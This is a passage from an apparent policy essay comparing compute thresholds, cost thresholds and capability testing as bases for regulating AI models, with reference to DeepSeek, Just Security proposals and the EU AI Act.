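A rule that counts only the final training run is easier to check but easier to avoid. A developer can move work into an earlier model, generate data separately or begin from someone else's weights. Counting all development spending would prevent some of this, but a regulator would have to decide which experiments belonged to which model. Large companies that explore many ideas would also look more dangerous than companies that copy their results.

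Whether a training run meets a cost threshold also depends on chip rental prices at the time. DeepSeek's $5.6 million run for V3 would have cost $4.2 million at $1.50 per chip-hour, which would put it below a $5 million threshold. A cost threshold weakens faster than a compute threshold because better methods reduce the number of operations and better chips reduce the price of each operation.

### What capability tests solve and leave unsolved

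Testing what a model can do avoids most of these problems. Tests can identify a dangerous model that was cheap to train and clear a harmless one that was expensive, and they apply equally to models trained from scratch and those distilled from a rival. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* proposes making access to the American market depend on passing tests for cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks, wherever the model came from.

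The choice of tests is then crucial. Another article in Just Security proposes standards for both open and closed models that would cover hidden backdoors, resistance to manipulation and ideological alignment with a foreign adversary. It argues that no Chinese model would currently come close to passing. Some of those qualities matter for security, but a test that every Chinese model fails would effectively ban those models, and political bias is weak evidence of whether a model can help someone build a weapon.

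Developers also have to finish all or most of a model before anyone can test it properly. By then they have spent the money and may have promised customers a release date. Regulators can get earlier warning from compute, so the EU's combination of a compute presumption and a capability test is better than either alone.

A model with a low score can still be dangerous. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) warns that models below the state of the art may pose systemic risks through wide use or the software built around them. For open models, regulators would also have to require tests of modified versions, like the tests OpenAI ran for gpt-oss, and specify how much budget and skill testers should assume an attacker has.
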